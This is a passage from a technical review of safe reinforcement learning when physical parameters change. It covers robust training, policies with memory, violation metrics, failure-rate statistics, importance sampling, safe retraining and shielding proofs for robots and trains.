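Robust training can raise scores a good deal without any adaptation. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained policies that read only the current state. They used an objective called R3C, for "robust return, robust constraint":

maximise the lowest expected return over P, subject to the highest expected cost over P ≤ β

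Here P is a set of possible environments and β is the cost limit. In the experiments, P contained three values of one parameter, such as pole masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The learner acted only in the nominal environment. For each action, the simulator also computed what the next state would have been in the other environments, and the learner updated its estimates with the lowest predicted return and the highest predicted cost.

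Mankowitz and colleagues tested agents on six tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, each at nine or ten unseen parameter values. The table gives average results for two underlying learning methods, D4PG and DMPO. Overshoot is how far the average cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't.

| Training objective | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
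|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Robust return | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Robust constraint | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

With DMPO, R3C raised the return by about 150 points and nearly halved the overshoot. The policies did not use memory; if they had, it would have been easy to credit this improvement to adaptation. The remaining overshoot is large relative to the limit, which was only 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks. The averages also combine different kinds of unseen values. Four of the nine test values for pole mass lie between the training values, whereas every test value for the walker's torso length is well above them.

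In one task, where the walker's thigh length varied, the robust policies' costs were far below the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies may be too conservative. A learner that could work out the thigh length might have walked faster by accepting higher costs within the limit, but without an oracle there is no way to tell how much it would have gained.

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduces RAMU, a method that achieved robustness with a single training environment. RAMU randomly rescales every component of each recorded change of state by up to 20 per cent in either direction. It does this five times, sorts the results from worst to best, and gives the worst ones more weight when it estimates future reward and cost. The policy's only input is again the current state.

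The experiments compared RAMU with several other training methods on five tasks. Depending on the task, the tests varied the pole's length from 0.75 to 1.25, the walker's torso length from 0.1 to 0.5, or the density of a four-legged robot's torso from 500 to 1,500. The table gives the share of policies that met the safety constraint across all tasks and test environments, along with reward and cost relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

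| Training method | Constraint met | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

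Domain randomisation met the constraint in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the standard learner, without using memory and after training on only the middle half of the test range. The same score from an adaptive learner would therefore not, by itself, show adaptation. Domain randomisation's score depends heavily on which parameter is randomised. When Queeney and Benosman randomised the pole's mass or the ground friction instead of the parameter they later tested, the share fell to 55 per cent. An adaptive method could easily beat that version, but this would be little evidence of adaptation.

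### Why the best policy usually needs memory

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain why a policy that ignores its history is generally not the best one for an unseen environment. After training, many possible environments still fit the learner's experience. From the learner's point of view, each test episode draws one of them without revealing which, so the environment is partly hidden even if the learner can observe the full state. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process), where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the limits of the learner's knowledge. They prove that a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time, provided that the assumed probabilities of the environments are right.

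In their first experiment, a learner sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right or has made 20 guesses. It loses one point for each wrong guess. DQN, a standard learner, kept repeating the same wrong guess because its policy depended only on the picture, which never changed.

Suppose an item has a 64 per cent chance of being a shirt and a 36 per cent chance of being a coat. A policy that always guesses "shirt" makes an average of 7.2 wrong guesses per episode. A policy with memory switches to "coat" after one failure and averages 0.36. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory picks labels at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of their chances. It guesses "shirt" 57 per cent of the time and "coat" 43 per cent, and averages 0.96 wrong guesses. Random guessing partly makes up for the lack of memory, but it is a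 poor substitute under a safety limit because the policy can repeat a dangerous mistake it has just made.

A second example from their proofs shows how far the best fixed policy can be from the best action. In environment A, pressing button 1 earns 1 point and pressing button 2 loses 2 points. In environment B, the buttons are swapped. Doing nothing earns 0 in both. If the two environments are equally likely, a policy without memory should do nothing at every step, even though that isn't the best action in either environment. A learner that remembers its rewards can press a button once, losing half a point on average, and then earn 1 point at every later step, so on average it is ahead after two steps.

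### When finding out is itself unsafe

Ghosh and colleagues consider only reward. Suppose that the wrong button causes a safety violation instead of losing 2 points. The learner then can't find out which environment it is in without a 50 per cent risk of a violation. If the constraint forbids all violations, the learner has to do nothing for the whole episode. Its adaptation gain is then zero, and it earns 1 point per step less than a learner that knows the environment, however good it is at learning. If the constraint allows an average of half a violation per episode, the learner may press one button once and adapt.

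The oracle's score may therefore depend on information that no safe learner could obtain, so a learner that scores far below the oracle is not necessarily bad at adapting. Unlike the learner with the buttons, the car can safely test its brakes, because doing so at 6.3 metres per second is not dangerous on snow or dry tarmac. If ice were also possible, a safe learner would have to start at 4.4 metres per second and speed up only once it had ruled out ice.

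Chen, Yu and colleagues, in *Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning* (2021), give a formula for the trade-off. They compare a policy that probes unfamiliar situations and then adapts with one that keeps to situations covered by its training data:

advantage of adapting ≥ Δc − Δp − γᴺ⁺¹ × Δs

The term Δc is how far the cautious policy falls short of the best one, and Δp is the return lost by probing. The last term covers the loss from being in a worse state after probing. N is the maximum number of probing steps, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

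In their illustration, a safe loop earns 1 point per round, and an untried action leads to either 100 points or a loss of 20. Trying it once is worthwhile because the learner can return to the loop even after a loss. Chen, Yu and colleagues note that heavy penalties increase Δp, and that unsafe states likely to end the episode increase Δs. If the bad outcome were a crash, there might be no later rounds in which to recover the loss. The formula also counts danger only as lost return, so a large enough reward could justify any crash, a trade that a safety constraint is meant to rule out.

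Some adaptation methods explore without accounting for danger. In *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation*, Song, Mavalankar and colleagues (2020) adapted a policy to a half-cheetah with 1.5 times its original mass, on which the original policy did poorly. To learn the new dynamics, the theoretical version of their algorithm runs the current policy up to a random time step and then takes a random action. This gives the learner varied data, but the random action could be unsafe, such as applying full throttle when a car is already at its top safe speed.

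### A simple learner with memory

The simplest way to give a policy memory is to use a recurrent network, which updates an internal summary at each step. Researchers often included recurrent policies as weak baselines, but Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, found that a carefully built recurrent policy matched or beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. Using separate networks to choose actions and to estimate their value was one of the most important design choices.

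In one test, the density and friction of a simulated half-cheetah were hidden and varied between episodes. In the worst tenth of cases, the recurrent learner had a higher return than MRPO, a method designed to do well in the worst cases. On the one-legged robot from Packer and colleagues' benchmark, the recurrent learner did about as well as EPOpt at interpolation and better at extrapolation. Packer and colleagues had got poor results with RL², which also uses a recurrent network, so their implementation may partly explain those results.

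The length of the history also had a large effect. For extrapolation with the one-legged robot, cutting it from 64 steps to 5 raised the success rate from 29 to 42 per cent, but in another task a longer history helped. Ni and colleagues picked the environments with the largest differences for this comparison, so the typical effect is smaller. They measured return and task success without safety constraints, so the results do not show whether memory reduces violations.

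Ni and colleagues also trained an oracle and a policy without memory, which are the two reference policies needed for the gaps. However, their oracles often scored lower than the recurrent learner, including on the half-cheetah with hidden density and friction. They attribute this to training the oracles with settings chosen for the recurrent learner. (In the tests of adaptive shielding, oracles had the further problem of unfamiliar inputs outside the training range.)

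Poorly tuned reference policies make an adaptive learner look better than it is. If the oracle is badly tuned, the learner seems to lose little by not knowing the environment parameters, and if the fixed policy is badly tuned, the learner seems to gain a lot by adapting. Experimenters should therefore put as much effort into tuning the reference policies as into tuning the learner.

### Checks that isolate adaptation

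Even a real lead over a policy without memory does not prove that a learner adapts to the parameters, because memory has other uses. In eight of the tasks that Ni and colleagues used, for example, the robot's positions or velocities were hidden, and a learner can work out a velocity from two successive positions whatever the robot's mass. One way to check is to train both policies at the nominal parameter value alone, where any benefit of memory must come from something other than adapting to parameters.

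A more direct check is to change the interaction history that the trained policy receives. The experimenter can withhold the history by supplying an empty one at every step, reset it once during the episode, or swap it for one recorded under different parameter values. The adaptive learner in the braking example would score as follows on snow and dry tarmac. The fixed policy would average 6.3 with no violations in every row.

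| History given to the learner | Average speed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8 | 0% |
| None | 6.3 | 0% |
| Its own, reset halfway through | 8.1 | 0% |
| A full history from the other road | 9.4 | 50% |

The swap makes the car drive at 12.5 on snow, where it would need 40 metres to stop, and at 6.3 on dry tarmac. Its average speed is the same as the oracle's, so the mistake shows up only in the violation rate. This check is suitable only for a simulator. It also needs a control, in which the replacement history comes from another episode with the same friction. If this replacement changes the behaviour just as much, the policy is reacting to something in the history other than friction.

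The swap is easier with some learners. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes a common approach in which researchers train a policy that receives the hidden parameters as inputs, then estimate those parameters from the history at test time. The experimenter can overwrite the estimate and see whether the behaviour changes.

A network may never have been trained on an empty history late in an episode, so withholding the history may lower its score because the input is unfamiliar rather than because useful information is missing. The experimenter should therefore also train a domain-randomised policy without memory from scratch, with the same parameter ranges and training budget. CASRL's comparison with PETS, which has no access to the history, was only a partial version of this check because the two methods also differ in other ways.

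The training budget needs to be defined in either simulated steps or computing time. For the same number of steps, the recurrent learner of Ni and colleagues took 17.5 times as long to train as MRPO, so a baseline given equal steps would get a very different amount of practice from one given equal computing time.

Comparing early and late steps takes less compute, since it needs no extra training. In the braking example, the adaptive learner averages 6.3 in the first fifth of the episode and 9.4 afterwards, whereas the fixed policy's speed never changes. In other tasks, every policy's reward changes during an episode. When a pole starts out hanging down, for instance, even a fixed policy earns more once the pole is upright. The adaptive learner's improvement therefore indicates adaptation only if it is larger than the fixed policy's.

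The experimenter can also change a parameter during an episode. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends training adaptive policies on data that include such changes, for example a payload added during a task. In a test, performance that drops after the change and then recovers suggests adaptation, unless the policy without memory recovers in the same way.

Tests at the nominal value also help, because a robust policy may stay cautious even there, as the walking robots of Packer and colleagues did. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises testing both nominal and held-out settings. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses safe reinforcement learning to adapt such "robust but inefficient" policies after deployment. An adaptive learner should score close to a specialist trained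 only at the nominal value, at least once it has had time to identify the conditions.

Researchers can also design a test that no fixed policy can pass. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers groups of linear systems that no single controller can stabilise just by multiplying the current state by fixed numbers. A controller that also uses a short history can stabilise the whole group. A cart whose motor may be wired backwards poses a similar problem, because a rule that pushes the cart towards the centre with one wiring drives it off the rail with the other. A learner with memory can give a small push, observe which way the cart moves, and reverse its pushes if necessary. The cart has room for one push in the wrong direction if it starts near the centre, but if it starts at the edge of its permitted stretch, even that push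 may be a violation.

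## How should violations be counted, and how many episodes are enough?

Researchers count unsafe time steps, count unsafe episodes, or compare the average cost with a limit, and these measures can rank the same learners differently. If a cart at the edge of its rail pushes the wrong way once, the mistake may add one to either count, while the average cost may still be within the limit. Rare failures are also hard to measure, because a test of ordinary length may not include any.

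### Time steps, episodes and totals

Because the violation rate is a share of time steps, it weights each violation by its duration. A cart that spends 40 steps past the edge counts 40 times as much as one that returns after one step, even if the crossing itself does the damage. Counting unsafe episodes treats the two carts alike. The violation rate therefore suits harm that builds up over time, such as damage from an overheating motor, while counting episodes suits collisions, where a single violation can do the damage.

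Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, measured violations by the percentage of episodes with a collision. On a 10-by-10 grid, they trained a classifier to recognise states from which a learner could hit a moving obstacle within two steps. The learner then had to navigate three new 15-by-15 grids, and switched to a predefined safe policy whenever the classifier flagged a state as dangerous. Each collision ended the episode. On the grid with the most collisions, Q-learning, a standard method, had collisions in 28.7 per cent of episodes with ordinary exploration and 6.2 per cent with the classifier.

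Each run lasted 2,000 episodes, so those rates correspond to about 574 and 124 collisions. Even 124 collisions might destroy a real robot, so a study of adaptation should report the total as well as the rate. With the classifier, the learner reached its goal in 86.0 per cent of episodes. It ran out of time in 7.8 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent under ordinary exploration, so some of the extra safety came from waiting.

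Zhang and colleagues ended episodes at the first catastrophe, which caps the count at one per episode, so an early fall counts the same as a late one. Reporting the number of steps before each catastrophe would have shown the cautious planner's advantage on the longest poles.

The same rule distorts the violation rate. Suppose one policy drops the pole at step 10 of every episode and another at step 100. If each episode ends when the pole drops, their violation rates are 10 and 1 per cent. If it continues to step 200 with the pole still down, the rates are about 95 and 50 per cent. Violation rates from studies with different stopping rules are therefore not comparable.

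When a study combines several trained policies, it averages cost a second time, which can hide violations of the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 10, half of the policies have an average cost of 2, and the other half have an average cost of 16. The overall average of 9 meets the limit, but half of the policies exceed it by 60 per cent. Reporting the share of policies that meet the limit, as Queeney and Benosman did for RAMU, avoids this problem. In LILAC+, Tomashevskiy sets both a cumulative budget and an allowable probability of violation, so a policy with a low total still fails if its probability of violation is too high.

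Near misses provide some information when there are no collisions to count. But in merging tests of FC-Goal, Tomashevskiy found that the minimum distance to other cars changed inconsistently while collisions fell sharply, and therefore treats distance only as a diagnostic. A small gap can mean that the car drove recklessly or that it merged efficiently in dense traffic.

### A score that can only rise

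Zhang and colleagues used the best reward so far as their score, but this can rise without any learning. If a learner's reward in each episode is just a random number between 0 and 100, its best reward so far averages 50 after one episode and 91 after ten, which looks like rapid adaptation. Comparisons between methods can still be informative because every method gets the same ten attempts, but erratic learners tend to score higher than steady ones with the same average reward.

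*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) shows how much reporting the maximum of several evaluations can affect a comparison. CURL, a method for playing Atari video games, had been scored by its highest result from ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored a rival method, DER, in the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL, so DER was probably the better method all along.

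A safety score based on the fewest violations in any episode would make a usually dangerous learner look safer than it is. For adaptation, it is more informative to plot the reward and violations of each episode separately, averaged over runs.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a trained policy completes 100 episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

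p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A policy that fails in 3 per cent of episodes would therefore still pass the test about one time in twenty. With 300 clean episodes the bound falls to about 1 per cent, and with 3,000 to about 0.1 per cent. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes.

The tests must be independent. One hundred episodes of 200 steps contain 20,000 time steps, but they amount to far fewer than 20,000 independent tests, because a cart that is safe at one step is likely to be safe at the next. One hundred episodes with the same pole test the policy on that pole only. The policy must also stay fixed, because if it is retrained between episodes, each episode tests a slightly different policy.

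Detecting small differences between methods takes even more episodes. If one method fails three times in 100 episodes and another fails once, the threefold difference could easily be due to chance. If both were equally safe, four failures would split 3–1 or 4–0, in either direction, about 60 per cent of the time.

### A corner where the policy always fails

A low average failure rate can hide a region where the policy always fails. In the adaptation ranges of CASRL's cart-pole, the pole's length, the pole's mass and the cart's mass are each drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 1.0. A policy that failed whenever all three were above 0.8, the top quarter of each range, and never otherwise would fail in ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/64 of the space, for an average failure rate of 1.6 per cent. But an engineer whose machine fell in that region would see the policy fail every time.

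The chance that 100 random episodes all miss the corner is (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or 21 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of parameters.

| Number of parameters | Share of the space in the corner | Chance that 100 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.2% | 47 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 21% | 191 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 68% | 766 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 91% | 3,067 |

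After 100 clean episodes with five parameters, we can still say that the average failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, but the rate for a particular machine may be higher. This upper bound also depends on the distribution of parameter values, so it no longer applies if real machines are heavier on average than the simulated ones.

One remedy is to test on a grid and show the results as a heatmap, as Chen and colleagues did. For three parameters, five evenly spaced values of each, including both ends of the range, give 125 settings. Running one episode at each setting is certain to find the corner, because the policy always fails there. For five parameters the grid needs 3,125 episodes, about as many as random testing needs for a 95 per cent chance of finding the corner. A grid can also miss a narrow failure region between its points, such as pole lengths from 0.68 to 0.72 metres.

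A heatmap has only two axes, so with three parameters it has to fix the third or average over it. In the example, a map of pole length against pole mass, averaged over cart mass, would show a failure rate of 25 per cent in the corner. Separate maps for light and heavy carts would show rates of zero and 100 per cent there.

Reporting the worst setting avoids the average, but it overstates the failure rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per cent at all 125 settings and the experimenter runs ten episodes at each. The chance that at least one setting will show three or more failures is still 76 per cent. The experimenter should therefore rerun the worst setting with fresh episodes and report the second result.

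### Searching for failures on purpose

A search can focus on settings where failure seems likely. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* applies this to agents that navigate simulated mazes about as well as humans on average. The search optimised the maze layout and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal.

The difficulty with a good learner is that it fails too rarely to reveal what its failures have in common. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got around this by studying weaker versions of the same learner. They tested their method on a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, in four steps:

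1. Collect episodes from less robust versions of the learner, which fail more often. Training has already produced much of this data.
2. Train a network to predict from an episode's starting conditions how likely a failure is.
3. Draw many possible starting conditions and pick those with the highest predicted risk.
4. Run the finished learner on them until it fails.

Random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as this search to find a failure in one task and 3,100 times as many in the other. Uesato and colleagues also tested 50 policies on random episodes, and 36 of them never failed, so random testing couldn't show which of the 36 was safest.

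The method could search over pole lengths and masses as easily as over starting conditions. It depends on the finished learner failing in roughly the same places as its weaker versions, so it may overlook a weakness that appears only late in training. A search that finds nothing is therefore only modest evidence of safety. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes the related criticism that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

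### From finding failures to estimating how often they happen

Failures found by a search say little about how common failures are, because the search chose the settings. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. The experimenter draws settings from a distribution q that favours risky ones, then multiplies each result by a weight:

weight = P(setting) / q(setting)

Here P is the ordinary distribution. In the three-parameter example, suppose the experimenter draws half of the settings from the corner, which normally gets 1/64 of them. Each failure then has a weight of (1/64) / (1/2) = 1/32. If 50 of 100 episodes are in the corner and all of them fail, the estimate is 50 × (1/32) / 100, or 1.6 per cent, which is correct. Its typical error is about a tenth of that, and random testing would need about 6,300 episodes to be as precise.

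Uesato and colleagues did this with their predicted risks. In one task they needed 750 runs for an estimate that took 11,000 with random testing. In the other they needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The gain depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose failures also occur in a second corner of the same size, which the experimenter doesn't know about. The biased draw picks it in only 0.8 per cent of episodes, so 100 episodes miss it 45 per cent of the time. When they do, the estimate is half the true rate, but its small error range makes it look trustworthy. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which an ordinary proposal distribution wastes many samples on safe settings between two failure regions. It uses a network to map the settings to a space where the regions are easier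 to cover, and tests this on simulated racing and on systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) deals with cases where many quantities vary at once, which makes a grid impractical.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use predicted risk to choose training scenarios as well. They point out that as a policy improves, uniform sampling finds fewer of its remaining failures, so further training on random scenarios achieves little. Their proposal distribution mixes the risk scores with a uniform share ε:

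q(s) = (1 − ε) × (risk score of s / sum of all risk scores) + ε / (number of scenarios)

The uniform share gives every scenario some chance of selection, including those the model wrongly predicts to be harmless, but a short test may still miss them. In simulated walking and object handling, the full system reduced failure rates by 59 to 67 per cent relative to the original policies.

### Episodes cannot replace training runs

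These calculations apply to one trained policy. Supporting a claim that a training method is safe requires several training runs, because the same method can produce a good policy with one random seed and a bad one with another. Testing one policy for more episodes only makes the estimates for that policy more precise.

Suppose one training run in five produces a policy that regularly drives off the rail. With three seeds, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three policies are fine. If each then completes 100 clean episodes, the 1 per cent bound for 300 clean episodes still doesn't apply to the method. After three good runs, the share of bad runs could be as high as 63 per cent. Ten good runs lower that limit to 26 per cent. CASRL and the cautious planner were tested with 10 seeds, and adaptive shielding with 3.

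The best way to divide a fixed number of episodes depends on how much the policies differ. The table shows the typical error in the estimated average failure rate for a method whose policies fail in 5 per cent of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds.

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 3.1 points |
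| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 2.0 points |

With three seeds, running a hundred times as many test episodes barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 300 episodes over ten seeds reduces it by about a third. However, each extra seed requires another training run, which usually takes far more compute than testing.

Agarwal and colleagues trained each of several methods 100 times on 26 Atari games. They averaged each run's score over 100 test episodes, but the results still varied considerably between small groups of runs. Published comparisons on these games mostly used 3 or 5 runs, while comparing median scores reliably appears to take 50 to 100 runs. These numbers are for game scores and may not apply to violation rates. A method could need more runs if rare bad ones cause most of its violations.

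Because large numbers of runs are impractical, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. Confidence intervals are useful for safety too, but the interquartile mean is a poor choice because it discards the runs with the most violations, which matter most in a safety test. If 15 of 20 runs have no violations and the other 5 have violations in 40 per cent of episodes, the ordinary mean is 10 per cent and the interquartile mean is zero.

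An engineer who plans to install one frozen policy on every machine can focus on running many episodes with it, because policies trained from other seeds won't be used. If each machine will retrain its policy after installation, the test has to repeat the whole adaptation phase many times, because each retraining is a new run that could go wrong.

### Going back to the original conditions

Adaptation can also damage safety that the learner already had. A policy retrained on long poles may start to drop short ones, and a test that ends with the long poles will not reveal this. He and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small classification problem in which a network had to learn a general rule and ten groups of exceptions. When the network was trained on all ten groups instead of just one, its accuracy on the other nine rose from 45.4 to 77.2 per cent. But this left room for fewer different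 ordinary examples, and accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 92.4 to 70.8 per cent. They therefore keep the original policy for their robots and switch to the specialist policy only when the predicted risk is high.

The experimenter can check for such losses by running the learner under the original conditions before and after adaptation, with the same parameter values and starting states both times. This check matters less for learners with frozen weights, such as SCARED, because clearing their history restores the original policy.

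Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, centred their experiment on this retest, using two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake the learner has to reach a goal without falling into holes, and in Poisoned Apple it has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. They trained a policy to be safe on one layout, retrained it on a second with the holes or apples moved, and then tested it again on the first.

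SafeAdapt limits how far retraining can change the weights. It first lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions in that state. It then computes a range for each weight such that any combination of weights within these ranges still leads to a safe action in every listed state. After each training update, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest permitted value.

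The learner takes the most probable action, so the calculation needs a condition that guarantees this action is safe. If a state has M safe actions, their probabilities must add up to more than M/(M + 1). With two safe actions, for example, the total must exceed two thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one third, while the unsafe actions share less than one third, so the most probable action is safe.

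Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with plain retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises but does not forbid changes to weights that were important for the old task. The table gives averages over 10 seeds. "Critical states" are those listed as having an unsafe action.

| World and method | Critical states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Reward, old layout | Reward, new layout |
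|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before retraining | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, plain retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before retraining | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple, plain retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
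| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, all three retrained policies got a perfect score on the new layout, and only the retest on the old one showed that plain retraining had made nine policies out of ten unsafe there. The two safety measures also give different results. The choice was safe in 88 per cent of critical states, but one wrong choice on the learner's usual path is enough to put it in a hole. In Poisoned Apple, every episode was safe after plain retraining, although the policy would have made a mistake in 7 per cent of critical states. Its path did not pass through those states, but it might from a different starting point.

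On larger versions of Frozen Lake, none of the plainly retrained policies stayed safe on the old layout, while every SafeAdapt policy did. The restriction on the weights had a price on the largest, an 8-by-8 grid, where SafeAdapt reached the goal of the new layout in 88 per cent of cases and the other two methods always did. (The results for that grid fit eight runs better than the ten reported, since 88 per cent is seven out of eight.)

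Treated as a sample, ten safe runs out of ten would give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of unsafe runs. SafeAdapt's claim is stronger because it rests on a calculation that covers every listed state. The calculation needs a finite list of states, which is easy to produce for a grid but not for a cart whose position and speed vary continuously. The claim also covers only the old task, so the learner may still fall into holes while it learns the new layout. The two layouts differ in where the hazards are, so the experiment does not show how much safety a learner would lose by retraining for a heavier pole or a more slippery floor.

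## Can safety be guaranteed for parameter values never tried?

Suppose an engineer can accept one failure in 10 million episodes. Showing this by testing would take about 30 million episodes without a failure. A mathematical proof can establish such a rate without running those episodes, and it can cover parameter values that nobody has simulated. But it requires an assumption about the new value, for example that it lies within stated limits or comes from the same distribution as the training values. Four recent proofs differ in this assumption and in their definitions of "safe".

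### A shield for a whole set of values

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, built shields for machines whose equations are known except for a few quantities. One example is a train that has to stop before a fixed point on the track. In a simplified version, a slope of unknown steepness pushes the train forward with acceleration p, while the brakes slow it at a rate B. From speed v, the stopping distance is then at most

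v² / (2 × (B − P))

where P is an upper bound on p. The shield allows the train to accelerate only if it could still stop in time after one more control cycle of acceleration, assuming the worst push P. Otherwise the train brakes. A train that can stop in time now can therefore also do so at the next cycle, and by induction at every later one. The argument holds for every p up to P, so nobody has to try the values one by one.

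At first, P is the largest push the engineer considers possible. The shield lowers it as measurements of the acceleration come in. If the measurement noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, averaging n independent measurements gives

P = average measured push + z × σ / √n

The number z depends on the acceptable chance of setting P too low, and is 5.2 for a chance of one in 10 million. The table assumes braking at 1 metre per second squared, a speed of 20 metres per second, an initial limit of 0.5 on the push, a σ of 0.2 and an average measured push of 0.1.

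| Measurements | Upper bound P | Guaranteed braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 400 m |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 289 m |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 251 m |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 236 m |
| Push known to be 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 222 m |

The first 25 measurements save 111 metres, but going from 100 to 400 measurements saves only 15 metres. If the slope varies along the track, the engineer also has to state how fast it can change, and measurements taken farther away give looser bounds. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise but brings in distant ones. Feng and colleagues let the learner choose how to weight the measurements, and its choices did as well as the best fixed rule in both train settings they tried.

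The learner must choose the weights without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could calculate 100 bounds, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and keep the most favourable. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63 per cent, and a bound that is too low is the kind the learner is most likely to pick. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, because by then the measurement may have influenced the train's position.

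### How the failure budget adds up

Each time the shield tightens a bound, it uses part of a failure budget, the total probability of failure that the engineer will tolerate. When the budget runs out, the shield stops tightening the bounds. If the bounds are correct, the train remains safe for as long as it runs, so one budget covers all of training on a single track.

The parameter values change every episode, so a bound inferred on a gentle slope may be false on the next track. The shield therefore starts each episode with the widest limits and a fresh budget. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the budgets, so a budget of 0.0001 per episode gives a bound of 10 per cent over 1,000 episodes. Feng and colleagues used 0.0000001, which gives a bound of 0.01 per cent over the same number of episodes.

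If the noise is Gaussian, cutting the allowed failure probability a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0000001, widens the margin around the average by only 40 per cent. This assumes that even very rare errors follow the Gaussian distribution. A loose sensor cable could produce errors larger than 5.2 standard deviations far more often than once in 10 million measurements, and the guarantee would then be wrong.

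The experiments compared the adaptive shield with a fixed shield, which always assumes the worst value, and with no shield. The table gives results averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, irregular track, low sensor noise | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, regular track, high sensor noise | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
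| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, so adaptation improved only the return. The learner with the fixed shield received similar estimates of the unknowns as inputs, so its return was lower mainly because of the shield's caution, not a lack of information.

The crash counts are consistent with the theorem but are only weak evidence for it. A training run of 400,000 steps contains at least 4,000 episodes. Even with a fixed policy, 4,000 episodes without a crash would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.08 per cent, which is thousands of times the proven figure.

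In the bridge task, the robot does not know where it can safely cross the river. It learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it saw the bridge. So the shield can handle a hidden safety limit as well as hidden physics.

All this requires an expert to write down the equations, the limits on the unknowns and the type of noise. The software then generates formulas that must be proved. The case studies produced 32 formulas in total, and 27 of them needed no human help or only trivial guidance. According to Feng and colleagues, an experienced user can prove the others in under an hour.

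### A new task from the training distribution

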